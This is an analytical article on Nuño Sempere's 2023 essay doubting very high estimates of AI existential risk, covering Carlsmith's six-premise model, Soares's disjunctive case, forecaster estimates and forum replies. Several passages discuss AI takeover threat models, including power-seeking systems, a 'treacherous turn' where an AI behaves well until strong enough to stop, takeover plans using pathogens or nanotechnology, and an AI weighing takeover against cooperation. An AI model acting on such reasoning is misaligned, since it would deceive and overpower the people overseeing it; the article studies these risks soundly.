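# Nuño Sempere's 2023 essay on skepticism about existential risk from AI

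## What the essay claims and what prompted it

On 23 January 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere published "My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence" on his blog and the EA Forum. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. People who worry that AI might cause such a catastrophe often call it "doom", and their estimate of its probability "p(doom)". Sempere's estimate was around 10%. He thought that estimates of 70 or 80% and above were probably wrong, and he wrote the essay to work out why they made him uneasy.

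Sempere already worked in forecasting when he wrote the essay. He is one of the three founders of Samotsvety, a group that puts probabilities on uncertain events (Samotsvety, 2022). His forum profile quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that the group had won a forecasting competition with a score around twice as good as the runner-up's. Sempere also worked at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a nonprofit that since 2019 has studied forecasting and how people form beliefs, according to the EA Forum's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute* entry. He says he built Metaforecast, a search tool that gathers predictions from many platforms, while working there.

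The essay also draws on his time around three other organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an early AI risk organisation with a reputation for very high estimates of doom. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran workshops on reasoning. Sempere also took part in ESPR, a summer camp for teenagers that CFAR organised until 2019. All three had close ties to the rationalist community, a movement that overlaps with EA and is strong in the San Francisco Bay Area.

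### The estimates he objects to

Sempere opens with an example of an estimate that troubles him, an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He later extends this concern to any probability of 70 or 80% or more for an AI catastrophe "within our lifetimes". He had recently met someone at an EA social event who put the chance of doom by 2070 at 96%. That person had also done badly on a calibration tool, a quiz that checks whether the things someone calls 80% likely turn out true about 80% of the time.

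One anecdote can't show how common such numbers were. A commenter on the EA Forum replied that near-certainty of doom was a marginal view, and that most people working on AI safety were well below 80%. A MIRI communications researcher, who defended very high estimates at length in the same thread, said that some EA friend groups would think a person dumb for giving an estimate below 90%, while others would think the same of anyone who took the subject seriously at all. So people in some circles did hold the position, and Sempere had spent time in or near those circles.

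Sempere writes that existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches humans across most intellectual work) is important, but that something has gone wrong when people treat it as all but assured. He calls the high estimates "probably just incorrect, insofar as a probability can be incorrect". He adds the qualifier because an estimate of 80% is compatible with either outcome, so his complaint has to be about the reasoning that led to the number.

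The MIRI researcher took this to mean that almost nobody could have evidence good enough to justify 70%. That claim is much stronger than saying that Sempere himself lacks such evidence, and the researcher thought it overconfident. The researcher also separated the danger from its timing, which "within our lifetimes" combines, and thought the case for extreme danger was very strong but the date far less certain.

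### What his own numbers imply

Sempere estimates about a 40% chance that building "advanced-power-seeking AI systems" will be both technically possible and affordable by 2070. He puts the chance of doom at about 10%, without giving a date.

If doom can come only through such systems, and both figures refer to 2070, then the chance of doom given that the systems become feasible is 0.10 / 0.40, or 25%. Relaxing either assumption lowers this figure, since part of the 10% would then belong to other kinds of AI or to later decades. Someone who shared Sempere's 40% on feasibility, and was certain that these systems would be fatal, would put the chance of doom through them by 2070 at no more than 40%. An estimate of 80% by that date therefore requires confidence both that the systems will be feasible by then and that they would be fatal.

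The feasibility question comes almost word for word from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report that Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the EA funder Open Philanthropy. But Sempere gets the name of the systems wrong. Carlsmith's abbreviation is APS, for "Advanced, Planning, Strategically aware", and it covers three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
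- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent reasonably accurately what it would mean to gain and keep power over humans.

The list does not include seeking power, which comes in at later steps of Carlsmith's argument as something an APS system might or might not do. Taken literally, Sempere's question is therefore narrower than Carlsmith's and already assumes part of what the later steps are supposed to establish. It seems more likely that Sempere made a mistake with the abbreviation than that he changed the question deliberately, because most of the Samotsvety forecasters had read the report, and the group had gone through it section by section over several weekly meetings.

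Assuming it was a slip, one can compare the two men's estimates directly. According to the summary *AI probability trees*, Carlsmith gave the feasibility premise 65%, and his full calculation put catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, or roughly 8% given feasibility. Sempere thought the systems less likely than Carlsmith did but, if his figure is anywhere near its ceiling, much more dangerous if they arrive. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, which narrows the gap. The comparison is rough, because Carlsmith's number covers only power-seeking AI and Sempere's "doom" is not limited to that. Still, by these numbers, Sempere's skepticism comes mostly from doubt that the systems will arrive in time.

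### How 10% compared with other estimates

Sempere's own forecasting group, Samotsvety, was more pessimistic than he was. In September 2022 it polled eleven of its forecasters, including Sempere, about the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. After dropping the highest and lowest answers and taking the geometric mean of the odds, it arrived at 25%. The estimate was 14% among the five forecasters who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining the group.

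Other estimates from around that time are harder to compare because people were answering different questions. The explainer *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* includes estimates from the researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace. Two more come from replies to Sempere's essay, one by a staff member at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, writing in a personal capacity, and the other by magic9mushroom, a user of the debate forum The Motte.

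| Who | What the estimate covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, April 2021 | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | about 5% |
| Carlsmith, May 2022 | The same | above 10% |
| Samotsvety, September 2022 | Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% (individuals: 3 to 91.5%) |
| Samotsvety, September 2022 | Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% (individuals: 4 to 98%) |
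| Sempere, January 2023 | Doom, no date given | around 10% |
| 80,000 Hours staff member | Existential risk from AI this century | near 5% |
| magic9mushroom | AI doom by 2100 | about 30% |
| Katja Grace | Extinction | 19% |
| Paul Christiano | Extinction | 20% |

Among these estimates, 10% is fairly low but not unusual. The ranges within Samotsvety are more striking than any of the averages. Eleven experienced forecasters, most of whom had at least read the same report, gave answers from 3% to 91.5%. With answers that far apart, an average is a poor guide to what the evidence supports, and a reader could take the spread as support for Sempere's distrust of confident estimates in either direction.

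One commenter was more distrustful of such estimates than Sempere. The commenter argued that the factors behind them vary by orders of magnitude, so one would expect the estimates to vary as much, yet hardly anyone says 0.1% or 0.001%. The commenter suspected that "5%" had become a polite way of saying "can't rule it out". The same suspicion applies to the 10% that Sempere states without deriving.

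Among other forecasters, 10% may have seemed alarmist. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a tournament on existential risk, held from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier contests) and 89 experts. The background material for the questions included the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% and Carlsmith's similar one. A participant who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 22% later guessed that many others saw 10% as the "doomer" position and were reluctant to look crazier than that. If so, Sempere's number would have placed him among the pessimists there.

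The day after the essay appeared, Samotsvety (2023) published new forecasts for AGI, defined as a system that can pass for a top-5% human with access to experts when questioned by judges trying to unmask it. van der Merwe and Stafforini, in *AI timelines, AI skepticism, and lock-in*, list Sempere as a co-author of the forecasts and report the group's figures as 10% by 2026 and 50% by 2041. These figures are hard to reconcile with Sempere's personal estimate of 40% for APS systems by 2070. The definitions differ, and contributors to a group average need not agree with it, but Sempere evidently expected advanced AI considerably later than his colleagues did.

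### What he distrusts, and the weaknesses he admits

Sempere gives three main reasons for his unease: long chains of reasoning that rely on fuzzy concepts, selection effects (the arguments people find and pass on are not a representative sample, which distorts their conclusions), and the social dynamics of the communities where the high estimates circulate. All three concern how people arrive at their estimates, not what AI systems will do. A reader who had given him feedback made a similar point, saying the essay came across as "a lot of this extremist thinking seems fishy" more than as a model of what will happen and why. Sempere's reasons for trusting an 80% estimate less are reasons to move away from 80%, but they don't by themselves show that 10% is the right estimate.

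Sempere also acknowledges that putting a gut feeling into words can turn into rationalising it, and says he may want to give weight to the unease itself even where the reasons he has found for it are poor. He acknowledges mixing controversial points with ones he considers dead obvious, and warns that parts of the text may read like a "bravery debate", an argument in which each side casts itself as the brave minority.

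Sempere's most serious admission is that he may be arguing against a view nobody holds any more. The essay is largely a reaction to a worldview he absorbed, and by his own account imperfectly digested, around ESPR, CFAR, MIRI and the rationalist forum LessWrong between 2016 and 2019. He says that to a large extent he is answering "a 'Nuño of the past' view". Someone who reached a high estimate of the risk in 2022 by studying modern AI systems could fairly reply that parts of the essay don't apply to them. The MIRI researcher's comments show that at least some of the older outlook still had an able defender in 2023.

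He also worries that, by discounting arguments for doom because of where they come from, he may have made it hard for any argument from those sources to change his mind. He lists some ways to address this: making predictions and seeing which views of AI do best, trying state-of-the-art models himself, and deferring to people he trusts for independent reasons. He was still suspicious in November 2025, when he wrote on the social network Bluesky that some people badly want particular AI threat models to be right and distort the evidence to fit them.

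### What he would do differently

Sempere does not think the gap between his estimate and the high ones matters much in practice, but he lists some changes of emphasis. He is somewhat more concerned about risks other than AI, including ones nobody has thought of yet. He is more favourable to measures that make civilisation robust in general, such as bunkers. He also prefers the aim of safeguarding humanity through the 21st century to a single-minded focus on AGI.

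One commenter thought Sempere was understating this, and a rough calculation supports the commenter. Suppose another disaster threatens to end civilisation before advanced AI arrives. Preventing it preserves humanity's chance of then surviving AI, which is 20% for someone whose p(doom) is 80% and 90% for someone whose p(doom) is 10%. By this estimate, the same work against pandemics or nuclear war is 4.5 times as valuable to Sempere as to the person he is arguing with. The priority of AI itself changes less, since even a 5% chance of doom could plausibly be civilisation's biggest problem, a point acknowledged in another exchange in the comments.

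Sempere's later work fits the broader outlook. He cofounded Sentinel and became its head of foresight. Its forecasters monitor current events for anything that could escalate into a global catastrophe and alert an emergency response team if the risk looks high enough. They treat AI as one hazard among several, and their examples include the invasion of Ukraine, cyberattacks and North Korean missile tests.

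The recommendation of bunkers drew the most specific objection. Sempere posted *Skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* on The Motte and invited readers to tell him if he was "the crazy one", and magic9mushroom answered point by point. Magic9mushroom argued that bunkers are good against many catastrophes but help against AI only in a "mutual kill", where the AI's capacity to manufacture things is destroyed along with everyone outside the bunkers. That might happen if an AI released a self-replicating agent that killed everybody and had no instructions to rebuild the AI afterwards. Magic9mushroom thought an outright AI victory was much more likely. In that case, people in a bunker would survive the first blow, but the AI would still be hostile and have far more industry than they had, and it would break the bunkers open within months or years.

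The gap between defeat and extinction gives this objection its force. On magic9mushroom's figures, humanity would lose all ability to fight back before 99% of people had died, but extinction would require killing more than 99.9995%, which leaves about 40,000 people out of eight billion. An AI most of the way from the first figure to the second would face no organised opposition and would have all the time it needed to look for shelters.

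The objection seems right about hostile superhuman AI, but Sempere's case for bunkers doesn't depend on denying it. He favoured them because they protect against a wide range of dangers, including unknown ones. The objection does mean that their value has to come almost entirely from risks other than an AI takeover, so the case for building them is stronger the further one's p(doom) falls below 80%.

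## Long arguments built on uncertain concepts

Sempere's unease about long chains of reasoning starts with whether AI doom is conjunctive, meaning that several things must all happen for it to occur, or disjunctive, meaning that any one of several is enough. People with high estimates of doom tend to call it disjunctive, because AI could go wrong in so many ways. Sempere was less sure, and on balance he thought it more conjunctive than disjunctive.

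The estimated chance of doom depends heavily on whether the steps are required for doom or for survival. Suppose there are six steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all six happening is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. This is the chance of doom if doom requires all six steps. If survival requires all six instead, the chance of doom is about 74%.

### Carlsmith's six steps

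Sempere's example of a conjunctive calculation is Carlsmith's. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of six premises about the period up to 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
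| Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith saw a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, and the disempowerment of everyone. Sempere uses much the same gap to argue that doom is conjunctive, because causing a large catastrophe and going on to cause extinction look to him like two distinct steps.

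The product is very sensitive to its inputs. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The note he added in May 2022, raising the total above 10%, doesn't include new figures for the separate premises, but raising each of the first five by about a seventh (65% to 74%, 80% to 91%, 40% to 46%) is enough to double the total. Reaching 80% would take much larger increases, since the six premises would have to average about 96%.

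Carlsmith also knew the standard objection to this kind of calculation, which Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". One can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. People are reluctant to give any stage a very high probability, so each extra stage lowers the product. They may also judge a stage without fully imagining that the earlier ones have happened. In a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, many safeguards have failed, and the next step is more likely than it looks today. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, so Carlsmith treated his product as a lower bound and said he would add a percentage point or two.

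As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%). He also listed six ways to avoid the catastrophe, any one of which would be enough, and got about a 95% chance of avoiding it. He didn't think these checks did much to remove the bias, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. But he pointed out that shortening an argument carries the opposite risk of hiding steps that all have to happen.

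### What has to go right

The reply Sempere had in mind was *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, by Nate Soares of MIRI, posting as So8res (2022). Sempere describes it as an argument that Carlsmith's method is biased. But Soares doesn't mention Carlsmith in the post and mentions the multiple-stage fallacy only in passing. He argues that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. He put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%, counting only ruin from AI systems with the wrong goals, not from deliberate misuse.

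Soares lists about fifteen conditions, in three groups. The first group concerns the state of the world. Some way of using AGI to prevent disaster must exist, a leading organisation must know of it, accept it and have enough time, and governments must not get in the way. Second, researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment (making an AI's goals match what people want), which includes noticing every lethal difficulty early enough to fix it. Third, the first organisation to reach AGI must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, heed warning signs and keep its technology from leaking.

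The fifteen conditions for survival aren't independent, as Soares says himself. If they were, and each had an 80% chance of being met, humanity would have a 3.5% chance of surviving. But a world that can solve one of these problems is more likely to be able to solve the rest, and a very good technical solution might make some of the others unnecessary. Suppose there is a 20% chance that humanity will prove competent enough to meet all fifteen. Then survival is at least 20% likely, however long the list. Soares accepts this, and names humanity's competence as the one variable that could undermine his whole argument. To put the chance of ruin above 90%, he therefore has to put the chance of that much competence below 10%.

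His main evidence is the American federal response to COVID. He says the government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought and warned citizens not to use such equipment. Sempere replied that the Department of Defense would be more likely to handle a threat from AGI and seemed much more competent, and he gave blocking exports of chipmaking equipment to China as an example of the kind of move it could make. Carlsmith offers some more encouraging examples, noting that countries have held back from human cloning and that nuclear weapons have spread less than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950. These examples make it hard to be more than 90% sure that humanity would fail to cope with AGI, though they don't show that it would succeed.

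Sempere's broader complaint was that Soares had stated his conditions without arguing for them. He found few mechanisms or counter-considerations in the post, and was left to judge each condition by how plausible it felt. This seems fair, although Soares called the list a toy model, and Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, explained that it was for readers who couldn't see where the word "disjunctive" came from. A commenter called titotal pointed out, more specifically, that Soares assumes an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity but never states this as a premise. Bensinger answered that human scientific ability is an accident of evolution and probably easy to beat by a wide margin. That is a reason to believe the premise, but the argument still depends on it, and Carlsmith had given something close to it only a 40% probability.

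The conditions for survival can also conflict. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a measure against one route to a bad outcome can make another worse. Restricting access to the most capable models guards against some dangers, but it gives up wide distribution, which is a defence against the concentration of power. When two conditions conflict, the chance of meeting both is lower than the product of their separate chances, which supports Soares's side of the argument.

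### Whether doom or survival is the conjunction

The MIRI researcher thought that people around Sempere might be running together four different claims:

- Someone finds Soares's arguments persuasive and therefore has a fairly high p(doom). The researcher agreed with this.
- Soares has "debunked" the idea that AI risk is conjunctive, with an argument no reasonable person could reject. The researcher thought this much too strong.
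- Soares and Yudkowsky have shown that reasoning in multiple stages is not reliable in general, unless there are strong prior reasons to think the outcome conjunctive or unlikely. The researcher agreed.
- Soares has shown that it is unreasonable to treat anything as conjunctive, so one can assume that AI risk isn't, without looking at the problem. The researcher rejected this and said that one has to look.

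Sempere could accept all of these verdicts. He thought a calculation like Carlsmith's could give a low number either because the method is biased or because the outcome really does require several conditions to all hold. He objected to people considering only the bias, and suggested splitting one's credence between the two explanations.

In the example of six steps at 80%, putting 70% on the reading in which doom needs all six and 30% on the reading in which survival needs all six gives a 40% chance of doom. An even split gives 50% whatever the six numbers are, because the chances of doom under the two readings always add up to 100%. Splitting credence over the shape of the argument is a reasonable guard against overconfidence, but it can't replace working out what the steps are and how they connect.

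One argument can have both shapes. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) calls one part of its case disjunctive because an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans through any of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. But the whole case requires several claims to be true at once: such systems don't value human survival, they have reason to kill everyone if they can, developers make them capable enough to do it, and no breakthrough in alignment or global coordination comes first.

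The disagreement is over how many safeguards must fail to cause doom. Suppose dangerous AI has a 65% chance of becoming feasible, and five independent safeguards each have an 80% chance of holding. The chance of doom is 65% × 67%, or about 44%, if any one failure is fatal, but about 0.02% if all five must fail. Real safeguards fall somewhere between these cases, and they tend to fail together. Soares's list reads as though nearly every item were indispensable, whereas Carlsmith thought people might contain and correct increasingly severe failures before any became permanent.

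One EA Forum commenter applied the same reasoning to the AI's side. An AI might have many possible plans for taking over, but each plan has many ways to fail, and humans have many ways to defend themselves. Plans that use nanotechnology or engineered pathogens need materials, a sophisticated laboratory and designs that work with little testing, while humans control the power supply and have armies. If an AI had ten independent plans, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be about 65%. But if all ten need the same laboratory, and the AI has a 10% chance of getting into it, the chance that any of them works can't exceed 10%. The commenter admitted to not having read deeply on the subject, but the point about shared obstacles holds anyway, and Soares conceded the same point about correlation in the case of survival.

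### Sound arguments with ill-fitting concepts

All these calculations assume that the steps describe the world well enough to justify assigning them probabilities. Sempere doubted this and gave an example from economics. He describes Georgism as the idea of raising all government revenue from a tax on land value. The usual argument is that, unlike a tax on income or goods, this tax won't distort decisions, because nobody can make more land and a site's value doesn't depend on what its owner does.

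Sempere thought the reasoning for a land value tax appeared sound, and it has persuaded many people. But someone has to measure the value of the land separately from the buildings on it, which might introduce inefficiency. He also cited a subtler objection from the economist David Friedman. As Sempere understood it, the tax rewards people for the difference their own improvement makes, when it should reward their Shapley value, a way of dividing a joint gain fairly among the people who produced it. If two projects are worth something only when both exist, each builder can claim the whole gain, and the two claims add up to twice the actual gain. The Shapley value gives each builder half.

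A tax on site value is a simpler example of the general problem, though not one of Sempere's. If someone owns two neighbouring plots and builds a railway station on one, the site value of the other goes up, and so does the tax on it, even though site value was supposed to be independent of the owner's decisions. The logic of the argument for the tax is fine, but one of its concepts doesn't quite match anything in the world. Sempere thought that such problems were fairly severe for predictions ten or thirty years ahead, where "the concepts shift like sand under your feet".

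"Misaligned" is one such concept. Carlsmith's third premise compares the difficulty of building systems that would seek power in situations they actually encounter with the difficulty of building systems that would not. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) instead makes a simpler claim, that some capable AI systems will develop goals misaligned with human goals, though it notes that its claims and Carlsmith's are not identical. The simpler claim is much easier to accept, because a system can have slightly wrong goals and never seek power. Someone who assigns it a probability of 90% and then uses that figure for Carlsmith's version more than doubles the final estimate without any new evidence. titotal similarly complained that Soares treated the alignment problem and existential risk as the same thing, when an AI could do things nobody wanted without causing extinction.

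### The case from novel software

The MIRI researcher's argument for doom is very short, so it is a good test of Sempere's worry. Setting aside timing, the researcher cited two essays on computer security and said they made it "quite easy" to reach a very high p(doom). The researcher reasoned that "extremely novel" software hardly ever works on the first try, and that people will eventually have to get AGI right on the first try.

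Another commenter objected that the essays were about software in general, and asked why the researcher didn't also conclude that "Powerpoint kills us with high probability". The researcher then listed some assumptions: general intelligence is very powerful, people can automate it, and it isn't friendly by default. Asked what "general intelligence" meant, the researcher defined it as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics or category theory, even though evolution never selected for either. Another commenter pointed out that calling the software "extremely novel" also assumed a sudden jump in capability shortly before AGI, which many safety researchers dispute.

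The argument also requires that nobody can repair the first serious failure. Microsoft can fix a PowerPoint bug in the next version, which is most of the difference between the two cases. So the short argument has at least six premises: novel software is difficult, general intelligence is powerful, it can be automated, it would be unfriendly by default, the first AGI would be novel, and there would be no second try. If each premise has a 90% probability, the probability of all six is 53%; at 95% each, it is 74%. These numbers could still support a dire forecast, but "quite easy" is wrong, and the argument has the hidden conjunctiveness that Carlsmith warned about.

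The researcher reasonably replied that one can add background assumptions to an argument forever (that AGI isn't thousands of years away, for instance), and that which ones to spell out depends on the audience. The researcher had only aimed to show that a reasonable person could hold an extreme view, given assumptions that Sempere hadn't called stupid, which is easier than showing that the view is right. Still, the short version of the argument left out the premise about a sudden jump, even though informed people disagreed about it.

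### Allowing for a wrong model

Sempere's remedy is to separate the probability that a model or argument gives from the all-things-considered probability, a final estimate that also allows for the chance that the model is wrong. He had a "weak impression" that some of the people most alarmed about AI skip this step. The 80,000 Hours staff member whose estimate was near 5% described doing something similar. This person found the arguments of well-informed pessimists persuasive, arrived at a middling-to-high probability, and then lowered it because of worries like Sempere's.

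He proposed several ways for Samotsvety to break up the question. In the broadest, the questions are whether AGI will be a big deal, whether it will then lead to problems, and whether those problems will be existential. Another starts with "Are we right about this stuff", followed by whether AGI is dangerous and will lead to extinction. Questions this broad rely less on any one theory of how AI will behave, but they are also vaguer. The versions that end with a question about extinction leave out futures in which humans survive but permanently lose power.

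The most useful of his proposals separates what is inside a model from what is outside it. One takes the model's probability, asks whether its concepts are robust enough to support a chain of inferences, and then estimates the risk if they aren't. In symbols, with *m* for the model's answer, *t* for one's trust in the model and *f* for the fallback estimate, the result is:

*t* × *m* + (1 − *t*) × *f*

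Suppose someone's model gives 80%, they trust it at 50%, and their fallback is 5%. Their overall estimate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5%, or 42.5%. With a fallback of 10%, even someone whose model gives 95% would have to trust it at about 82% to reach an overall estimate of 80%. That is a lot of trust to put in a forecast about a technology that doesn't exist yet, and it is the best support in this part of the essay for Sempere's suspicion of very high probabilities.

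But the same formula can raise an estimate. If a model's estimate is 2%, one's trust in the model is 50%, and the fallback is 10%, the result is 6%. Doubting the model moves the result towards the fallback, whether that is higher or lower, and Sempere doesn't explain how to choose the fallback. Elsewhere in the essay, he writes that the higher someone's probability goes, the more unknown unknowns should push it towards 50%. If that rule also applied to low probabilities, it would raise his own estimate.

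Treating Carlsmith's 5% as the output of a pure model and then lowering it for model error also risks correcting for some of the same doubts twice. He had already tried, "hazily", to allow in his probabilities for two general doubts about his argument: that it described "a very specific way things could go", and that most of the people he discussed it with already shared his concern.

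## Timelines and how much advanced AI would change

Sempere distrusted some concepts that are older than the technology they are now used to describe. MIRI and others began working on AI risk in the 2000s, before deep learning (training large neural networks on data) came to dominate AI research. Sempere thought the arguments from that period were about a different kind of machine, and that people were too quick to expect its dangers soon.

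### From imagined machines to trained networks

The early arguments that Sempere had most absorbed drew on two pictures of AI. One was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. A program *n* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. AIXI drops the programs that its observations rule out, then takes the action with the highest expected reward across the rest. Nobody can build AIXI because no computer can carry out the full calculation.

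The other picture was a much stronger version of Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. Eurisko used rules of thumb, including rules for changing its own rules, and Lenat used it to design the fleets that won him a war-gaming tournament two years in a row.

Someone who thinks about such machines can easily come to worry about alien values, a drive for world domination, behaviour that converges on maximising one quantity, and self-improvement. Another worry was the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop. Sempere thought this way of thinking was useful for finding things that could go wrong, but didn't show that they would. He expected some of the concerns to apply to deep learning but wasn't sure which, so he lowered his estimate of the probability of doom.

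The MIRI researcher thought deep learning had raised the risk because it is an opaque and indirect way to build an intelligent system and gives developers few ways to control what goes on inside. The researcher conceded that deep learning also makes it more likely that roughly human-level AIs will exist for a few years before far more capable ones, but saw no way to use those years to prevent a disaster.

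Sempere asked what the researcher was comparing deep learning with. He compared it with "seed AI", a program that starts out modest and improves itself. A seed AI would have a goal written into its core, and nobody knows how to write such a goal properly. Deep learning seemed safer to him because a deep learning system does the kinds of things its training reinforced. He thought GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, was "wildly more safe" than an equally capable seed AI would be.

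The researcher answered that this was the wrong comparison because GPT-3 isn't an AGI. A fair comparison would be between an AGI made by deep learning and an AGI grown from a seed, or between GPT-3 and the limited programs that people would have built on the way to seed AI. This objection seems right, so GPT-3's harmlessness is weak evidence about AGI, but the objection doesn't show that deep learning is the more dangerous route.

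The two also started from different expectations. The researcher recalled that, in about 2010, MIRI expected progress in AI to bring at least some new understanding of how intelligence works. Deep learning was bad luck compared with that hope, because it worked early, without much new understanding, and with methods that are hard to inspect. It could still be good luck compared with a self-improving program that has a badly written goal. Whether deep learning should raise or lower someone's p(doom) therefore depends on which of these they expected.

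On The Motte, magic9mushroom thought that aligning neural networks is probably impossible, but that an AI that wanted to build a more capable successor would face the same problem. It would also need a lot of data and computing power even to try. Both obstacles make rapid self-improvement harder, and make it more plausible that a hostile AI will try to take over and fail before a stronger one succeeds. This possibility had led magic9mushroom to halve an earlier estimate of the probability of doom.

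### Dangers that hold in the limit

Sempere accepts that an arbitrarily powerful intelligence would be a great danger to humanity, and that AI will eventually far exceed human ability if it keeps improving. He objects when people use this argument to support claims about specific dangers in the near future. Dangers that are extreme in the long run may first appear in limited, less harmful forms. Even a model that correctly predicts when AI will pass human level doesn't predict when the dangers of superintelligence (AI far beyond any human in nearly every field) will arrive.

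A commenter on the EA Forum quoted a similar point from Katja Grace, who suspected that people thinking about AI risk treat any nonzero force as "arbitrarily intense". In her examples, they assume that some pressure to build AI agents will lead to extremely agentic systems almost at once, and they call a regulation worthless if it won't stop every dangerous project. Grace added that her suspicion was quite possibly unfair.

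The same commenter thought people underrate how much a cautious AI would have to lose. Suppose an AI can get 70% of what it wants by cooperating with humans, and a failed takeover would leave it with nothing. It then has reason to attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 70%. Imperfect human defences can therefore deter it, as long as they keep up as AI grows more capable.

The MIRI researcher replied that weak early systems do nothing to stop dangerous later ones. In the researcher's view, people had made this mistake in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, each time treating the weakness of existing AI as a reason not to worry about future AI. The researcher argued that weak systems are a reason to expect AGI later, and that extra time helps only if people use it to solve alignment. The researcher asked Sempere what AI could do to save the world five or more years before it could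 end it, or whether the benefit was just more time "to notice the smoke".

Other commenters thought that noticing warning signs could matter a lot. magic9mushroom expected a failed AI takeover to make drastic policies politically possible, such as going to war with countries that neglect AI safety. Someone else on the EA Forum proposed a global moratorium on AGI, pointing to the taboo on human genetic engineering. The researcher thought a ten-year delay might be easier to achieve than alignment, but that a ban of fifty years or more would be far harder than any political task humanity had ever managed. The commenter replied that even ten years would be hugely valuable, because people might understand the problem very differently by then.

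Milder early dangers lower p(doom) only to the extent that people react to them. If there is a 50% chance that a serious but survivable incident comes first, and the reaction to it halves the remaining risk, the total risk falls by a quarter. Sempere's argument needs an account of how people would react, which the essay doesn't give.

### As big as the industrial revolution

Sempere also doubted that AGI has to change everything. He thought AI might meet some forecastable definition of AGI without being very impressive or world-changing, even if it would have seemed like magic to earlier generations. People would adapt to it as they did to electricity, the internet and social media. Sempere was willing to concede that AGI could be as transformative as the industrial revolution, but not that it would therefore be "maximally transformative".

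The MIRI researcher saw no reason to use the industrial revolution as a model, because science and reasoning are not much like a steam engine. An AI with human scientists' general ability could work in all the sciences at once and use discoveries in one to advance others. The researcher would be "really, really surprised" to see an AI that could do everything a human physicist can but couldn't do other sciences or outperform people.

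The researcher expected AI to overtake human scientists much as it overtook professional players of the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to being unbeatable by the best. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can play millions of games against itself, whereas many scientific questions need experiments that take time. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* gives other reasons why the gap between AGI and superintelligence might be long. Training data may make it easier to improve within the human range than to go beyond it, and AI can be far better than people at some skills while failing badly at others. Its main argument for a short gap is that AI could speed up its own improvement.

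AI might also change the world a lot without outdoing the best scientists. One commenter pointed out that large companies are powerful but slow, because people are hard to coordinate, and that companies run by AI could be powerful, fast and coherent. magic9mushroom expected shareholders to replace managers with AGI, from line managers up to the chief executive, because it would be cheaper. This would also put the AGI in a good position to do harm. Sempere is still right that "very transformative" doesn't imply "maximally transformative". But the comparison with the industrial revolution is less reassuring if the change takes years instead of generations.

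Commenters also discussed whether new technology goes well by default. One suggested that optimists start from the observation that important new technologies usually work as intended. Pessimists can answer that developers of revolutionary technologies have almost never shown much foresight about the long-term effects. The commenter cited social media companies, and the food industry and obesity, as examples. On this view, a 5% chance of doom is like a 95% chance that AI will solve all the world's major problems, which is a strong claim.

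If doom means extinction, that equation overlooks the many outcomes between doom and a world without major problems, a range humanity has been in for all of recorded history. The commenter acknowledged that the argument works better if doom includes losing most of humanity's potential. Someone else replied that well-informed people who differed only in their starting assumptions should have converged by now, and that blaming those assumptions excuses everyone from finding out why they disagree. The first commenter then described the disagreement as a difference in worldviews, especially about how incompetent most institutions are.

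### Unknown unknowns

Sempere expected unforeseen events to mostly delay AGI. For example, a pandemic or a nuclear war might disrupt supply chains. He allowed that some surprises could speed it up instead.

A delay lowers the chance of doom by 2070 more than it lowers the chance of doom at any time. magic9mushroom guessed that even a global thermonuclear war would set AI back by only 20 to 30 years, but later admitted that this went too far, because errors in computer chips might delay it for longer. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2045, a 25-year delay moves it to 2070 and leaves the danger to the next generation. The MIRI researcher cared much less about the date than about the outcome, and thought human extinction would be no less of a tragedy if it came a few years after the researcher's own death.

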